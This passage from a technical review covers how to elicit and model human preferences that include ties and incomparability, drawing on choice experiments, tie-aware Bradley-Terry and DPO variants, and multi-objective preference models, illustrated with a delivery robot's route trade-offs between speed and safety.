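By several measures, people who could defer made more consistent choices, when they did choose, than people who were forced to choose. For most people who deferred, a model with incomplete preferences fitted their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. In that model, people choose an option if it is better than all the others and otherwise defer. Those who deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, and in the forced group, indecisive people were more likely to contradict themselves. So some of the inconsistency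 in forced-choice data, which a detector might classify as noise, probably comes from people who had no preference to report.

Deferral still does not show why someone had no preference. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they could have deferred to learn more about them. The second experiment removed this opportunity, but people could still have deferred to gain time to think or to avoid an unpleasant decision. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

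There was also some evidence that people in the forced group worked out their preferences during the experiment, without receiving new information. This complicates the use of repeats, because the second answer may reflect a preference formed since the first. A customer who had no preference between A and B on Monday may have one by Friday.

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl let participants choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds on the same two sums of money, or let a random device decide between them. About half made choices inconsistent with models that assume both complete preferences and a standard rule about mixing options with a sure payment. A second experiment tested whether people had complete preferences but broke that rule, or had incomplete preferences. About half behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts,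 and the researchers ruled out mistakes and failures to notice small differences as explanations. This is stronger evidence of incomplete preferences than deferral provides, but the difficulty came from unknown odds. In the robot's case, that is closer to not knowing how safe a route is than to being torn between speed and safety.

Gerasimou let participants select several options at once, then fitted three models to each person's choices. The models assumed stable preferences that could include indifference, incompleteness or both. One of the models explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of people well, usually with a single best-fitting set of preferences. A detector built on this format would have no reliable preferences to use for the remaining 40 per cent or so.

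### Reporting indifference and indecision separately

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes the most relevant experiment for a four-answer format, because participants could report indifference separately from an inability to rank. They compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on a future date. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not. More than 1,300 people took part across all versions of the experiment.

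If researchers respond to "I don't know" by picking an option at random, people who like randomising will give that answer too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead estimated each person's preferences from their answers, and paid them according to what the estimate predicted for a question they never saw. The estimate left out questions the person could not answer. Participants therefore had a reason to give a ranking when they were sure of it, and to withhold one that might mislead the researchers.

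In the main sample, 39 per cent of people said at least once that they could not rank two gambles. But people gave this answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and those who ever used it did so about 7 per cent of the time. A developer who offers a "neither" option on random pairs may therefore collect very few such answers. It is more efficient to offer it on pairs that a range of weights or an ensemble has already picked out.

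People seem to have used the two answers to mean different things. They said they could not rank the gambles mostly when the gambles were relatively far apart, where a tie or a failure to notice a small difference is less likely. They also took the longest to give this answer.

The experiment also addresses the difference between ignorance and incomparability. People might be unable to rank two gambles because they are unsure how likely a verb is, or because they are unsure how much risk they want to take. Of the 47 per cent who were uncertain about the probability, 43 per cent reported at least one pair they could not rank, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain. When the researchers told new participants the exact probability, the share of people reporting such pairs stayed the same, and the share of comparisons they could not make fell only slightly. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude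 that imprecise tastes are the main cause. If so, most of these flags would remain however much data about the options was added, as flags for A and B should. An epistemicist could reply that people were ignorant of their own exact attitude to risk, and the experiment cannot exclude that.

When the same participants had to choose between the same gambles without the extra answers, they violated transitivity far more often. Incompleteness and indifference explained about a third of these violations. In at least one comparison, 95 per cent of people stated a strict preference and then chose the other gamble when forced, which casts doubt on self-reports. Some researchers, including Eliaz and Ok, treat reversals as a sign of incomplete preferences, but they could also be slips. Reversals were most common for the pairs that other people most often said they could not rank, which suggests that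 many participants lacked a preference without realising it. If so, the share of people who choose "neither" underestimates α, and researchers need to repeat questions to find pairs where people are less sure than they think.

### Moral choices

Choices between gambles or headsets have low stakes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines 20 interviews by Keswani and colleagues about who should receive a donated kidney. Each interviewee talked through three comparisons. One interviewee had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had one dependent, and a patient who would live twenty more years and had none. The interviewee reasoned that ten more years could mean a parent left behind a young adult rather than a child, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

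Flanigan and Si, and separately a language model, coded all 60 comparisons for five signs of indecision: explicit statements of difficulty, self-correction, going back and forth, long hedging, and discomfort with having to choose. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on at least two of their three comparisons.

These figures show that forced answers often hide hesitation, but they provide little evidence about its cause. The coding counted phrases such as "probably" and "I guess" as hedging, but people also use them when they are tired, short of information or just polite. Someone could also go back and forth between two equally good options. The coded rate is best treated as an upper estimate of how often people would use an indecision option, and the 3 per cent for simple gambles is probably a lower estimate.

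Flanigan and Si cite two other findings that suggest people will report indecision if allowed. McElfresh and colleagues (2021) gave participants an explicit indecision option in kidney-allocation choices, and participants used it often. Rosas and colleagues (2019) found that many people directly reported conflict when judging dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others.

### What forced answers cost

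Flanigan and Si also simulated what happens when a learner trusts answers from people who could not really decide. Each simulated person judged candidates for a scarce resource by five features, each with a fixed weight. In some comparisons the person was undecided, either indifferent because no feature that mattered differed much, or conflicted because important features favoured different candidates. The learner used the Bradley-Terry model. The simulations covered 40 sets of true weights and three ways of answering when undecided.

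| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important feature that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, the learned rule gave up only a small share of the available value in each decision. But the learned weights were wrong by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, and in the worst decisions the rule gave up a large part of what was at stake. When people fell back on their most important feature, the learner overrated that feature in 38 of 40 runs. A robot could make the same mistake with an operator who says "safety first" whenever a choice is hard. It would learn a lower weight for speed than the operator holds, and would eventually stop classifying the choice between A and B as hard.

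Letting people report indecision avoided these errors and also made learning faster, even compared with forced answers that followed the learner's assumed model perfectly. At a medium level of indecision, the average loss after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent with indecision reports, 1.2 per cent with those forced answers and 1.8 per cent if the learner discarded indecisive answers. After 100 questions, the total error in the weights was 0.014, 0.16 and 0.34 respectively. Forced answers did better only when the person was undecided about almost everything.

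In the routes example, an indecisive answer can be more informative than a preference. If an operator with a single weight prefers A to B, the weight could be anything above 0.5, but if the operator says the two are equally good, it must be very close to 0.5, so discarding that answer would remove the most precise evidence in the dataset.

In these simulations, a single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate answers for indifference and conflict. A developer who only wants the weights can therefore add one button, which is easier to explain than two. This result does not help with building a detector, because each simulated person had one exact set of weights, and learning those weights quickly is a different task from separating the pair A and B from the pair A and A′. The simulated people also reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the learner chose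 its questions carefully. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may overuse the "undecided" option to save effort, and that the gains may be smaller with randomly chosen questions.

Some preferences also concern a whole rule, and no number of answers about single cases will reveal them. Flanigan and Si describe someone who cares mainly about treating two people equally across two decisions, and slightly about helping one of them, a relative. Within each decision, equality favours neither person, so the answers reflect only the wish to help the relative, and a learner would infer a rule that gives the relative everything. Likewise, an operator who wants to divide traffic risk fairly between two neighbourhoods may answer "equal" whenever the robot asks which one to drive through today. If the robot breaks ties by taking the first street on its list, one neighbourhood will bear all the risk.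 A developer should therefore also ask people to compare complete policies, for example over a month of deliveries.

### Can people tell incomparability from uncertainty?

Wang doubts that adding an "incommensurable" answer next to "equal" would work, because respondents would have to reliably distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference. Wang thinks this takes rigorous conceptual work that the general public cannot be expected to do. Training a small group of experts would avoid this problem, but their answers would not represent everyone else's values.

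The evidence is against Wang on indifference. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants did not need philosophical training to use two different answers, and their pattern of answers makes sense.

Wang has a better case on uncertainty. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, the share of people who reported at least one pair they could not rank rose from 39 to 76 per cent. The extra reports probably came from confusion about the options, but people made them with the same button as the other reports. The 95 per cent who contradicted themselves also show that people often do not know they lack a preference.

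However, respondents do not have to classify their own difficulty. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed a payment scheme that determines which choices under uncertainty could come from broad classes of complete preferences. Choices outside that set reveal an inability to rank the options. They found that choices that violated standard expected utility often could not be explained by more flexible models with complete preferences either. They also found that people deliberately randomise because of indifference, incomplete preferences, or hedging, where they want a mixture because it protects them against a bad outcome. A detector that treated all deliberate randomising as a tie would therefore misclassify incomplete preferences and hedging.

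A developer can take the same approach with simpler tools. People who answer "neither" may be wrong about why, but they can still say whether E is better than B and whether a safety report on route A would help them decide. Those answers separate the causes. This does not fully answer Wang, because the earlier experiments with small improvements also produced many answers that fitted no cause neatly. But a few experts can do the difficult conceptual work when designing the questions, without imposing their own values on the answers.

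### A recommended format

The format below offers each person four plainly worded answers and follows each answer with a check. It avoids the word "incomparable" because people understand it in different ways.

| First answer to "A or B?" | Follow-up | Result that confirms the answer | Cause to assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is better" or "B is better" | Repeat on another day, in the opposite order | The same route wins | No flag |
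| "They are equally good" | Compare E with B | E wins | Tie |
| "Neither is better, and a slight improvement to one would not settle it" | Compare E with B, and E with A | Still neither against B, but E beats A | Incomparable |
| "I would need to know more" | Provide the information, then ask again | The person gives one of the other answers | Ignorance |

If the follow-up contradicts the first answer, the detector should record the pair as unresolved for that person. Every answer has a follow-up, so nobody can finish sooner by declining to choose. The developer should also repeat a sample of the second, third and fourth answers, show the routes in random order, and store an anonymous code for each person, because the repeats can't be used to measure τ without it.

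Saravanan and colleagues provide formulas for the amount of data that guarantees the right response. Suppose there are Q questions, the acceptable chance of any mistake is δ, and the true values of τ and α are all at least Γ away from their thresholds. It is then enough to collect, for each question,

- (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) answers with "neither" allowed,
- (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) repeated pairs, and
- (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) anonymous forced votes.

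For one question and a 5 per cent chance of a mistake, this gives the following numbers.

| Distance from the thresholds, Γ | Answers with "neither" allowed | Repeated pairs | Forced votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 958 | 15,320 | 61,280 |
| 0.2 | 240 | 3,830 | 15,320 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 1,703 | 6,809 |

With a hundred questions, each would need about twice as many answers. Few developers could collect that many, but the formulas are conservative by design. For the artificial test, which had a Γ of 0.13, they would require about 20,200 repeated pairs per question, but the test used at most 64.

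A cheaper plan is to have 240 people answer each important question twice, choosing from all four answers each time. By the same kind of bound, the measured shares of "equally good", "neither" and "need to know more" will all be within 10 percentage points of their true values with 95 per cent probability. If the votes for A and B are close to even, a normal approximation gives τ to within about 0.13. The separate forced votes are unnecessary, because these answers already give μ. This is still too many answers to collect for every pair, so the developer should reserve the plan for pairs that the weight range or an ensemble has flagged, and use the results to check the cheaper votes on the rest.

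τ does not apply to a robot with a single operator, because there is no second person who could disagree. Asking the operator about A and B hundreds of times would mostly test their memory, so it is better to vary the two routes' scores, as when eliciting a weight range, and repeat a few of the comparisons later. Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of comparisons per person realistic, which is enough for a rough estimate of the range.

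## Fitting preference models with separate answers for equal and incomparable

People can judge only a few of the pairs of options that a robot will encounter, so the developer needs a model that predicts their answers to the rest. Most preference models give each option a single score. Developers can extend such a model to predict "equal", but predicting "incomparable" requires at least two scores per option.

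### Ties with a single score

The Bradley-Terry formula, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) for a lead of d, leaves no room for a tie, because the two options' chances of winning always add up to 1. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed that judges cannot notice small differences, and subtracted a threshold t from each side's lead:

P(1 is better) = σ(d − t) and P(2 is better) = σ(−d − t)

The remaining probability goes to "equal". Davidson's version of 1970 instead preserves the Bradley-Terry odds among people who name a winner, which are e^d to 1 in favour of option 1. It also makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

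P(1 is better) = e^(d/2) / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

P(equal) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

The table uses a weight of 0.5 for speed, with t = ln 3 (about 1.1) and ν = 1, so that equally good options tie half the time. Each cell gives the percentages for "first is better", "second is better" and "equal".

| Pair | d | Bradley-Terry | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0 | 50 / 50 / – | 25 / 25 / 50 | 25 / 25 / 50 |
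| A and B | 0 | 50 / 50 / – | 25 / 25 / 50 | 25 / 25 / 50 |
| A with a speed of 9, and B | 0.5 | 62 / 38 / – | 35 / 17 / 48 | 32 / 19 / 49 |
| A and D | 3.75 | 98 / 2 / – | 93 / 1 / 6 | 75 / 2 / 23 |

With these settings, "equal" is the most likely answer until the lead reaches about 0.85 in the Rao-Kupper model and 1.39 in Davidson's. Both models therefore behave like a noisy version of Luce's semiorder, in which a chooser compares options on one scale and misses differences below a fixed threshold.

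Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, built both extensions into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training language models on human choices. DPO needs no separate reward model. It calculates an answer's reward by comparing how likely the trained model is to produce that answer with how likely the original, or reference, model was. For two answers, the difference in reward is

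d = b × (ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂))

where p is an answer's probability under the trained model, q is its probability under the reference model, and b sets how closely the two models must agree. Training on a winner and a loser increases d. Developers usually discard ties, as the makers of Llama 3 did with pairs of similar quality. In the extended versions, a pair labelled as a tie pushes d towards zero instead.

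In one experiment, a model translated each Chinese sentence into English 32 times. The translations with the highest and lowest automatic quality scores formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO had to treat one member of each tied pair as the winner, and adding these pairs made the trained model's translations worse. The extended versions of DPO used the same pairs without this loss. Training on tied pairs also kept the model closer to the original, even with ordinary DPO.

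This is a good way to use ties, but it assumes the labels are right. Two translations with nearly the same quality score might be tied, or one might be fluent but inaccurate and the other accurate but clumsy. Training pushes d to zero in both cases. Even when d is zero, the trained model can produce one answer more often than the other. If the reference model recommended A twice as often as B, d is zero when the trained model still does so, and a tester who looked only at the trained model's output would find a preference for A.

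### Why "incomparable" needs a second score

Suppose the developer adds an "incomparable" button but keeps one score per route. The operator always answers "equal" for A and A′ and "incomparable" for A and B. If all three routes have the same score, d is zero for both pairs, so the model must predict the same mixture of answers for both, even though the labels are perfect.

Giving B a different score does not solve the problem, because a model with a single score per option can only base "incomparable" on the size of the difference between two scores. If it uses "equal" for small differences, "incomparable" for medium ones, and a clear preference for large ones, some faster version of A will score a medium amount above A. The model will then classify the two as incomparable, even though the faster version dominates A.

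In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take a more general approach and let people abstain. The probabilities of choosing each option can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the share of people who decline to choose. This theory allows a much wider range of training methods than Bradley-Terry does, but it has no separate answers for ties and incomparable options.

One of its rules also fits the robot badly. Under this rule, if people prefer two options to a third without ever abstaining, they never abstain between those two either. In Zhou and colleagues' example, people looking for an indoor activity prefer both a zoo and a maze to a library, so they should be able to choose between the zoo and the maze. For the robot, A and B both clearly beat D at every weight the operator accepts, so the rule would forbid abstention on A and B, the pair for which the operator most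 needs it.

### The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* gives each option one utility per objective and predicts four answers. Let n be the number of objectives, and let δ₁ to δₙ be the first option's leads on them, which are negative where it trails. Every answer has a score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / 2 |
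| Second is better | −(δ₁ + … + δₙ) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γS + β |

S measures how much the leads differ from one another. If m is the average lead, then

S = √((δ₁ − m)² + … + (δₙ − m)²)

For two objectives, this simplifies to |δ₁ − δ₂| / √2. The model converts the scores for all four answers into probabilities with a softmax.

The parameter α is a person's general tendency to answer "equal", and is unrelated to the share of undecided answers for which the same letter stood earlier. β is the general tendency to answer "incomparable", and γ controls how strongly a conflict between objectives adds to it. The paper requires any model of this kind to behave sensibly in four extreme cases:

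- If the first option leads by the same amount on every objective and this lead grows without limit, "first is better" becomes the most likely answer.
- If it trails in the same way, "second is better" becomes the most likely answer.
- If all the leads shrink to zero, "equal" becomes the most likely answer.
- If the leads have the same size but not all the same sign, and they grow without limit, "incomparable" becomes the most likely answer.

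The model meets these conditions if α is positive, β is zero or negative, and γ is large enough. The next table shows the probabilities for two objectives with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.6.

| Leads | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| (0, 0) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| (2, 2) | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

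For (2, −2), the leads cancel out, so each preference scores 0. S is 4/√2, or 2.83, which gives "incomparable" a score of 1.70. The probability of "equal" for two identical options is only 0.35 because α is low. Raising α to 2 would increase it to 0.71.

For two objectives, γ is closely related to the weight range. When β is 0 and the first option has the larger lead on speed, "first is better" is more likely than "incomparable" if

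(1/2 − γ/√2) δ₁ + (1/2 + γ/√2) δ₂ > 0

The left-hand side is the difference in weighted score when speed has a weight of 1/2 − γ/√2. The first option therefore has to win even at the weight least favourable to it. This is the unanimity rule for weights from 1/2 − γ/√2 to 1/2 + γ/√2. A γ of 0.6 gives a very wide range, 0.08 to 0.92, while the operator's range of 0.4 to 0.6 corresponds to a γ of about 0.141. If one objective's utilities are on a larger scale than its scores, the centre of the range moves away from 0.5.

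The next table treats the routes' scores as their utilities and shows the most likely answer for each pair.

| Pair | Leads | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (5, −5) | Incomparable, 0.95 | Incomparable, 0.43 |
| A and A′ | (0, 0) | Equal, 0.35 | Equal, 0.35 |
| A and D | (8, −0.5) | A is better, 0.52 | A is better, 0.91 |
| E and A | (0.1, 0.1) | Equal, 0.35 | Equal, 0.35 |

With a γ of 0.6, the model assigns "incomparable" a probability of 0.45 for A and D, because those routes tie at a weight of 0.06, just outside the range. It also treats E's tiny advantage over A as a tie. This is a reasonable prediction of a person's answer, but it is wrong about the routes, because E dominates A.

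A sensible model should also never rate "incomparable" above a preference when one option dominates the other. This puts an upper limit on γ, so that γ has to lie between

(n − 2)√n / (4√(n − 1)) and √n / (2√(n − 1))

| Objectives | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The lower limit on γ comes from pairs in which all the objectives but one favour the same option. Their combined lead makes a preference more likely, and γ has to be large enough to outweigh it. The upper limit comes from pairs in which one option is better on one objective and equal on the rest. That option dominates the other, but its leads are unequal, so a large γ makes "incomparable" too likely. With two objectives, the upper limit is the value of γ at which the weight range covers all of 0 to 1. With four or more, no γ satisfies both limits,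 and the developer has to accept errors on one kind of pair or the other.

### What the four answers cannot reveal

Developers fit the model by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual answer. For Bradley-Terry with a linear score, this loss is convex, so any minimum training reaches has the lowest possible loss. The paper proves that with two or more objectives, the loss cannot be convex in the leads if the model behaves correctly in the four extreme cases.

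The proof considers leads of (x, −x) as x goes from very negative to very positive. "Incomparable" has to be the most likely of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there exceeds a quarter and its loss approaches a finite value. A convex curve that approaches finite values at both ends has to be flat, so the probability of "incomparable" is constant along the line. A similar argument shows that the probabilities of the two preferences are constant, so the probability of "equal" is too. But "equal" has to be more likely than "incomparable" in the middle and less likely at the ends, which is impossible if both probabilities are constant.

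Training may stop at a solution that is not the best one. The guarantee for such a solution includes an error term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers, and more data does not reduce this term. For two objectives, the paper gives a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a limited number of convex problems. No efficient procedure is known for three objectives, so a developer would have to train from several starting points and keep the best result. The non-convex loss is not evidence against the model as a description of people, since Zhou and colleagues show that theories of human choice are compatible with such losses.

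The developer also cannot tell from the answers whether a conflict is mild with a wide weight range or severe with a narrow one. Doubling the part of the utilities that differs between objectives and halving γ leaves every probability the same. For example, leads of (2, −2) with a γ of 0.6 and leads of (4, −4) with a γ of 0.3 both give "incomparable" a probability of 0.60. The robot's designer can remove this ambiguity by measuring speed and safety directly and making each utility depend only on its own score. This option isn't available to a developer who learns both objectives from the answers.

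With three or more objectives, the answers do not determine the individual objectives, because the model uses only the sum of the leads and S. For example, leads of (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) both have a sum of 3 and an S of 2.45. With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives "first is better" a probability of 0.46 and "incomparable" a probability of 0.35 in both cases, although the first option dominates in the first case and loses on one objective in the second. Infinitely many sets of utilities can fit the same answers.

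Two sets of utilities that fit the answers equally well predict the same flags, but they may differ on which objectives are in conflict. This ambiguity therefore matters less for raising flags than for explaining them. The sum of the utilities is also the same in both sets, so a robot that weighs all its objectives equally would still learn the right behaviour.

The paper illustrates these results in a five-by-five grid, using 5,000 comparisons per run and averaging ten runs. With two objectives (reaching a target and staying near the top row), the learned rewards closely matched the true ones. With a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the learned rewards for the other two. The simulated expert followed the model exactly, and the researchers gave the learner the true γ. The experiment therefore shows what the model can recover under ideal conditions,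 but not whether people answer as the model assumes.

### Adding up the evidence on each side

Flanigan and Si use a simpler model that keeps the evidence for each option separate. It multiplies each lead by that objective's weight, then adds the positive results to get s⁺ and the sizes of the negative ones to get s⁻. Two quantities follow:

- Valence, r = s⁺ + s⁻, is the total evidence on both sides.
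- Decisiveness, κ = s⁺ − s⁻, is the difference between the two sides.

If r is below a threshold r₀, the person is indifferent. If r is at least r₀ but κ is between −kr and kr, the person is conflicted. Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more evidence. The table uses route scores divided by 10, a weight of 0.5 for each objective, k = 0.2 and r₀ = 0.005.

| Pair | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | Result |
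|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Conflicted |
| A and A′ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent |
| A and D | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 0.375 | A is better |
| E and A | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | E is better |
| E and B | 0.255 | 0.245 | 0.5 | 0.01 | Conflicted |

Bradley-Terry is the special case in which both thresholds are zero, so only κ matters. Since κ is zero both for A and B and for A and A′, the model also needs valence to distinguish a tie from a conflict.

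The fraction k is another way to state the weight range. The first option wins if (1 − k)s⁺ is at least (1 + k)s⁻, so it wins even when the weight of every objective in its favour is cut by a fraction k and the weight of every objective against it is raised by the same fraction. With k = 0.2 and equal weights, the weight on speed runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The operator's range therefore gives the same boundary between a preference and a conflict in this model, in the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model and under the unanimity rule.

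The evidence model has a clear advantage when there are more objectives. If one option dominates, s⁻ is zero and κ equals r, so the model cannot classify the pair as a conflict however many objectives there are. It also distinguishes leads of (3, 0, 0) from leads of (−1, 2, 2), which have the same κ at equal weights but a different r. However, the developer has to know the objectives in advance and measure each one, so that only the weights and thresholds remain to learn. In simulations, Flanigan and Si's learner was almost as fast when it had to estimate the thresholds along with the weights as when it was given the true thresholds.

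Flanigan and Si set both thresholds to 0.25 in one set of simulations. With r₀ at that level, E and A count as equal, because r is only 0.01. A low r₀ keeps such small improvements from counting as ties, but it assumes that the person notices them. The developer can set r₀ based on the smallest improvement that the operator reliably notices in the control for the small-improvement test.

### Learning hidden utilities from acceptable choices

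Both of these models use answers about pairs, but a Gaussian-process model can learn from menus, where the person keeps every option they find acceptable. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar options usually have similar values. The model starts with one such distribution for each hidden utility and updates it after every choice. It then gives each option a range of plausible utilities, which is wide where the data are sparse.

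Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person rejects an option only if a kept option beats it on every hidden utility. For a menu of two, let x₁ and x₂ be the first option's leads on two hidden utilities, and let s be the amount of noise. Then

P(keep only the first) = Φ(x₁/s) Φ(x₂/s)

P(keep only the second) = Φ(−x₁/s) Φ(−x₂/s)

and the remaining probability goes to keeping both. The hidden utilities need not be speed and safety. For the operator, they could be the weighted scores at 0.4 and 0.6, which are (5, 6) for A, (6, 5) for B and (2.1, 1.4) for D. With s = 0.2, the model would predict that the operator almost always keeps both A and B, and almost always rejects D in favour of A. If the hidden utilities were speed and safety themselves, the model would reproduce the false alarm of the Pareto front for A and D.

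*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also describes a version based on E-admissibility, Levi's rule of keeping only options that are best on at least one utility. The two rules agree on pairs of options if no utilities are exactly equal. On larger menus, Levi's rule can drop a compromise route that the first rule keeps, so a developer who assumed the wrong rule would learn the wrong utilities from the same choices.

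This approach handles ties badly. Benavoli and colleagues assume that no two distinct options are equal and interpret "keep both" as incomparability. If the operator keeps both A and A′ because they are equally good, the model has to make A better on one hidden utility and A′ better on another. For a true tie, the formula gives a probability of only one half to keeping both and one quarter to keeping each option alone, but a person who sees no difference would not answer that way.

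Larger menus limit the error. If the operator always rejects A and A′ when E is available, both must be below E on every hidden utility. If they are only slightly below E, their utilities must also be close to each other. A developer could then treat a pair as tied when their learned utilities differ very little. But it is simpler to collect "equal" as a separate answer and give it its own term in the model.

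### Conflict, habit and noise

All of these models can fit "incomparable" answers that have nothing to do with incomparable options. Some people avoid the effort of choosing, and some press the button whenever a question is unfamiliar. The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model provides the most direct test for **habit**, because

ln(P(incomparable) / P(equal)) = β − α + γS

With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.6, this is −0.5 for A and A′ and 3.74 for A and B. For two routes with half the conflict of A and B, such as (6.75, 4.25) and (4.25, 6.75), it is 1.62. The ratio should rise with S in this way if "incomparable" is a response to conflict, and stay flat if it is a habit unrelated to the routes. The developer therefore needs pairs with the same kind of trade-off at different sizes, because without them β and γ can account for the same answers.

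Flanigan and Si's model has no separate term for a habit of answering "undecided", so people who overuse that answer would make k or r₀ look larger than it is and the learned weight range too wide. The developer can check for this with B and D, because B dominates D and no weight range makes them incomparable. If 10 per cent of answers to this pair are "incomparable", the developer should suspect habit, carelessness or a missing objective before trusting the other flags.

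Noise enters each model differently. In the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, the size of the utilities determines how consistent the answers are. Multiplying every utility by ten while keeping γ at 0.141 would raise the probability of "incomparable" for A and B from 0.43 to more than 0.99, and would make "E is better" the most likely answer for E and A, at 0.47. A developer who chooses an arbitrary scale for the utilities would therefore also be choosing the amount of noise.

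In Flanigan and Si's model, noise affects the boundary between a preference and a conflict, but "equal" has a probability of 1 when r is below r₀ and 0 otherwise. This is too strict for real answers. A single accidental "equal" for A and B would force r₀ above 0.5, and at equal weights, A and D would then count as equal too, since their r is only 0.425. The model needs a small chance of error at this boundary before anyone fits it to people's answers. The assumed form of the rest of the noise is less worrying. When Flanigan and Si had the learner estimate a more flexible form, learning with four possible answers was about as fast as before, while learning from forced choices became slower.

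Poor discrimination is harder to exclude in the Gaussian-process model. With one hidden utility, its formula gives "keep both" a probability of exactly zero, because Φ(x/s) and Φ(−x/s) add up to 1. One "keep both" answer therefore rules out a single utility, even if the person only failed to notice a small difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes the missing alternative, a single utility where the person keeps both options if their difference in utility is below a threshold, and does not count this as proper incomparability. The developer should fit both models and compare how well they predict new answers, including answers from the two-sided improvement test, which a single utility with a fixed threshold cannot pass.

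A person may also answer "incomparable" because they don't know enough about the options. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a person may keep several options for this reason or because the options conflict, and their model represents both cases in the same way. The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model covers only conflict, so the developer has to remove answers that reflect missing information before fitting it. The Gaussian process does show how uncertain the developer is about the person's utilities. If the plausible utilities for A and B cover a wide range, the detector should ask for more choices. If the range is narrow and the utilities still conflict, more choices of the same kind will not change the flag.

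### The wrong number of objectives

The multi-objective Bradley-Terry model assumes that the developer knows how many objectives there are. If the developer fits one utility when the operator has two, S is always zero, and the chance of "incomparable" cannot depend on conflict. If β and α are also so low that "incomparable" and "equal" never occur, the model becomes ordinary Bradley-Terry. If "incomparable" never occurs but "equal" still can, it becomes Davidson's model of ties.

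Leaving out an objective can also hide a conflict. Suppose the operator also cares about comfort, and a road near route A is half a point faster and just as safe, but cobbled. The operator finds the two routes incomparable. A model with only speed and safety has no evidence against the faster road, so Flanigan and Si's formula cannot produce a conflict. Repeated "incomparable" answers for a pair in which one option seems to dominate are therefore a useful sign of a missing objective. A model that learns its own utilities may hide this sign by distorting its utilities for speed or safety to fit the answers.

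Fitting a model with too many objectives causes false conflicts. For example, if the operator answers "incomparable" whenever the map on the screen is cluttered, a flexible model with a spare utility could learn clutter as an objective and mark as incomparable every pair shown with a cluttered map.

The usual way to choose the number of utilities is to see which model best predicts answers it did not learn from. Benavoli and colleagues use approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the model predicts each choice from all the others. This should remove utilities that fit only random noise. But a consistent habit is predictable, so cross-validation would keep the utility for clutter. Showing the same routes on a plainer map would reveal the mistake, because a real conflict between speed and safety would remain.

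Finding the fewest utilities that reproduce a given set of preferences is not a practical alternative because the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The resulting utilities might not match the operator's objectives anyway, since one utility can combine two objectives that happen to agree in the data.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly about their priorities. The person first describes in words how the decision rule should behave, and the developer turns each priority into a measurable objective. After each comparison, the person explains the answer, and any new priority joins the list. The learner then reinterprets the earlier answers with the longer list. Flanigan and Si have not tested this procedure, and the translation from words to numbers could go wrong. But the person would probably mention comfort after the first comparison with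 the cobbled road, and the developer could ask whether a cluttered map should matter at all.

Even with the right objectives, every one of these models may fit the operator imperfectly. For the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model, the paper shows that the error then includes the gap between the operator's real answers and the model's best possible predictions, and that more data does not close this gap. A developer can look for the gap by comparing the predicted and actual shares of all four answers, separately for ties, clear winners and trade-offs of different sizes. A model that predicts the right overall share of "incomparable" answers could still predict too many of them for A and A′ and too few for A and B.

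## Checking language-model agents

Most of the methods above require reading an agent's scores or changing the weights it gives its objectives. Neither is usually possible with an agent built on a language model. Suppose the delivery firm replaces its route planner with a language model that reads a description of the routes in ordinary words and picks one. The model has no explicit weight for speed that a tester could set to 0.4 and then to 0.6. The tester can only ask it questions and observe its choices, and the results depend heavily on how the tester words the question.

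### Preferences stated in the prompt

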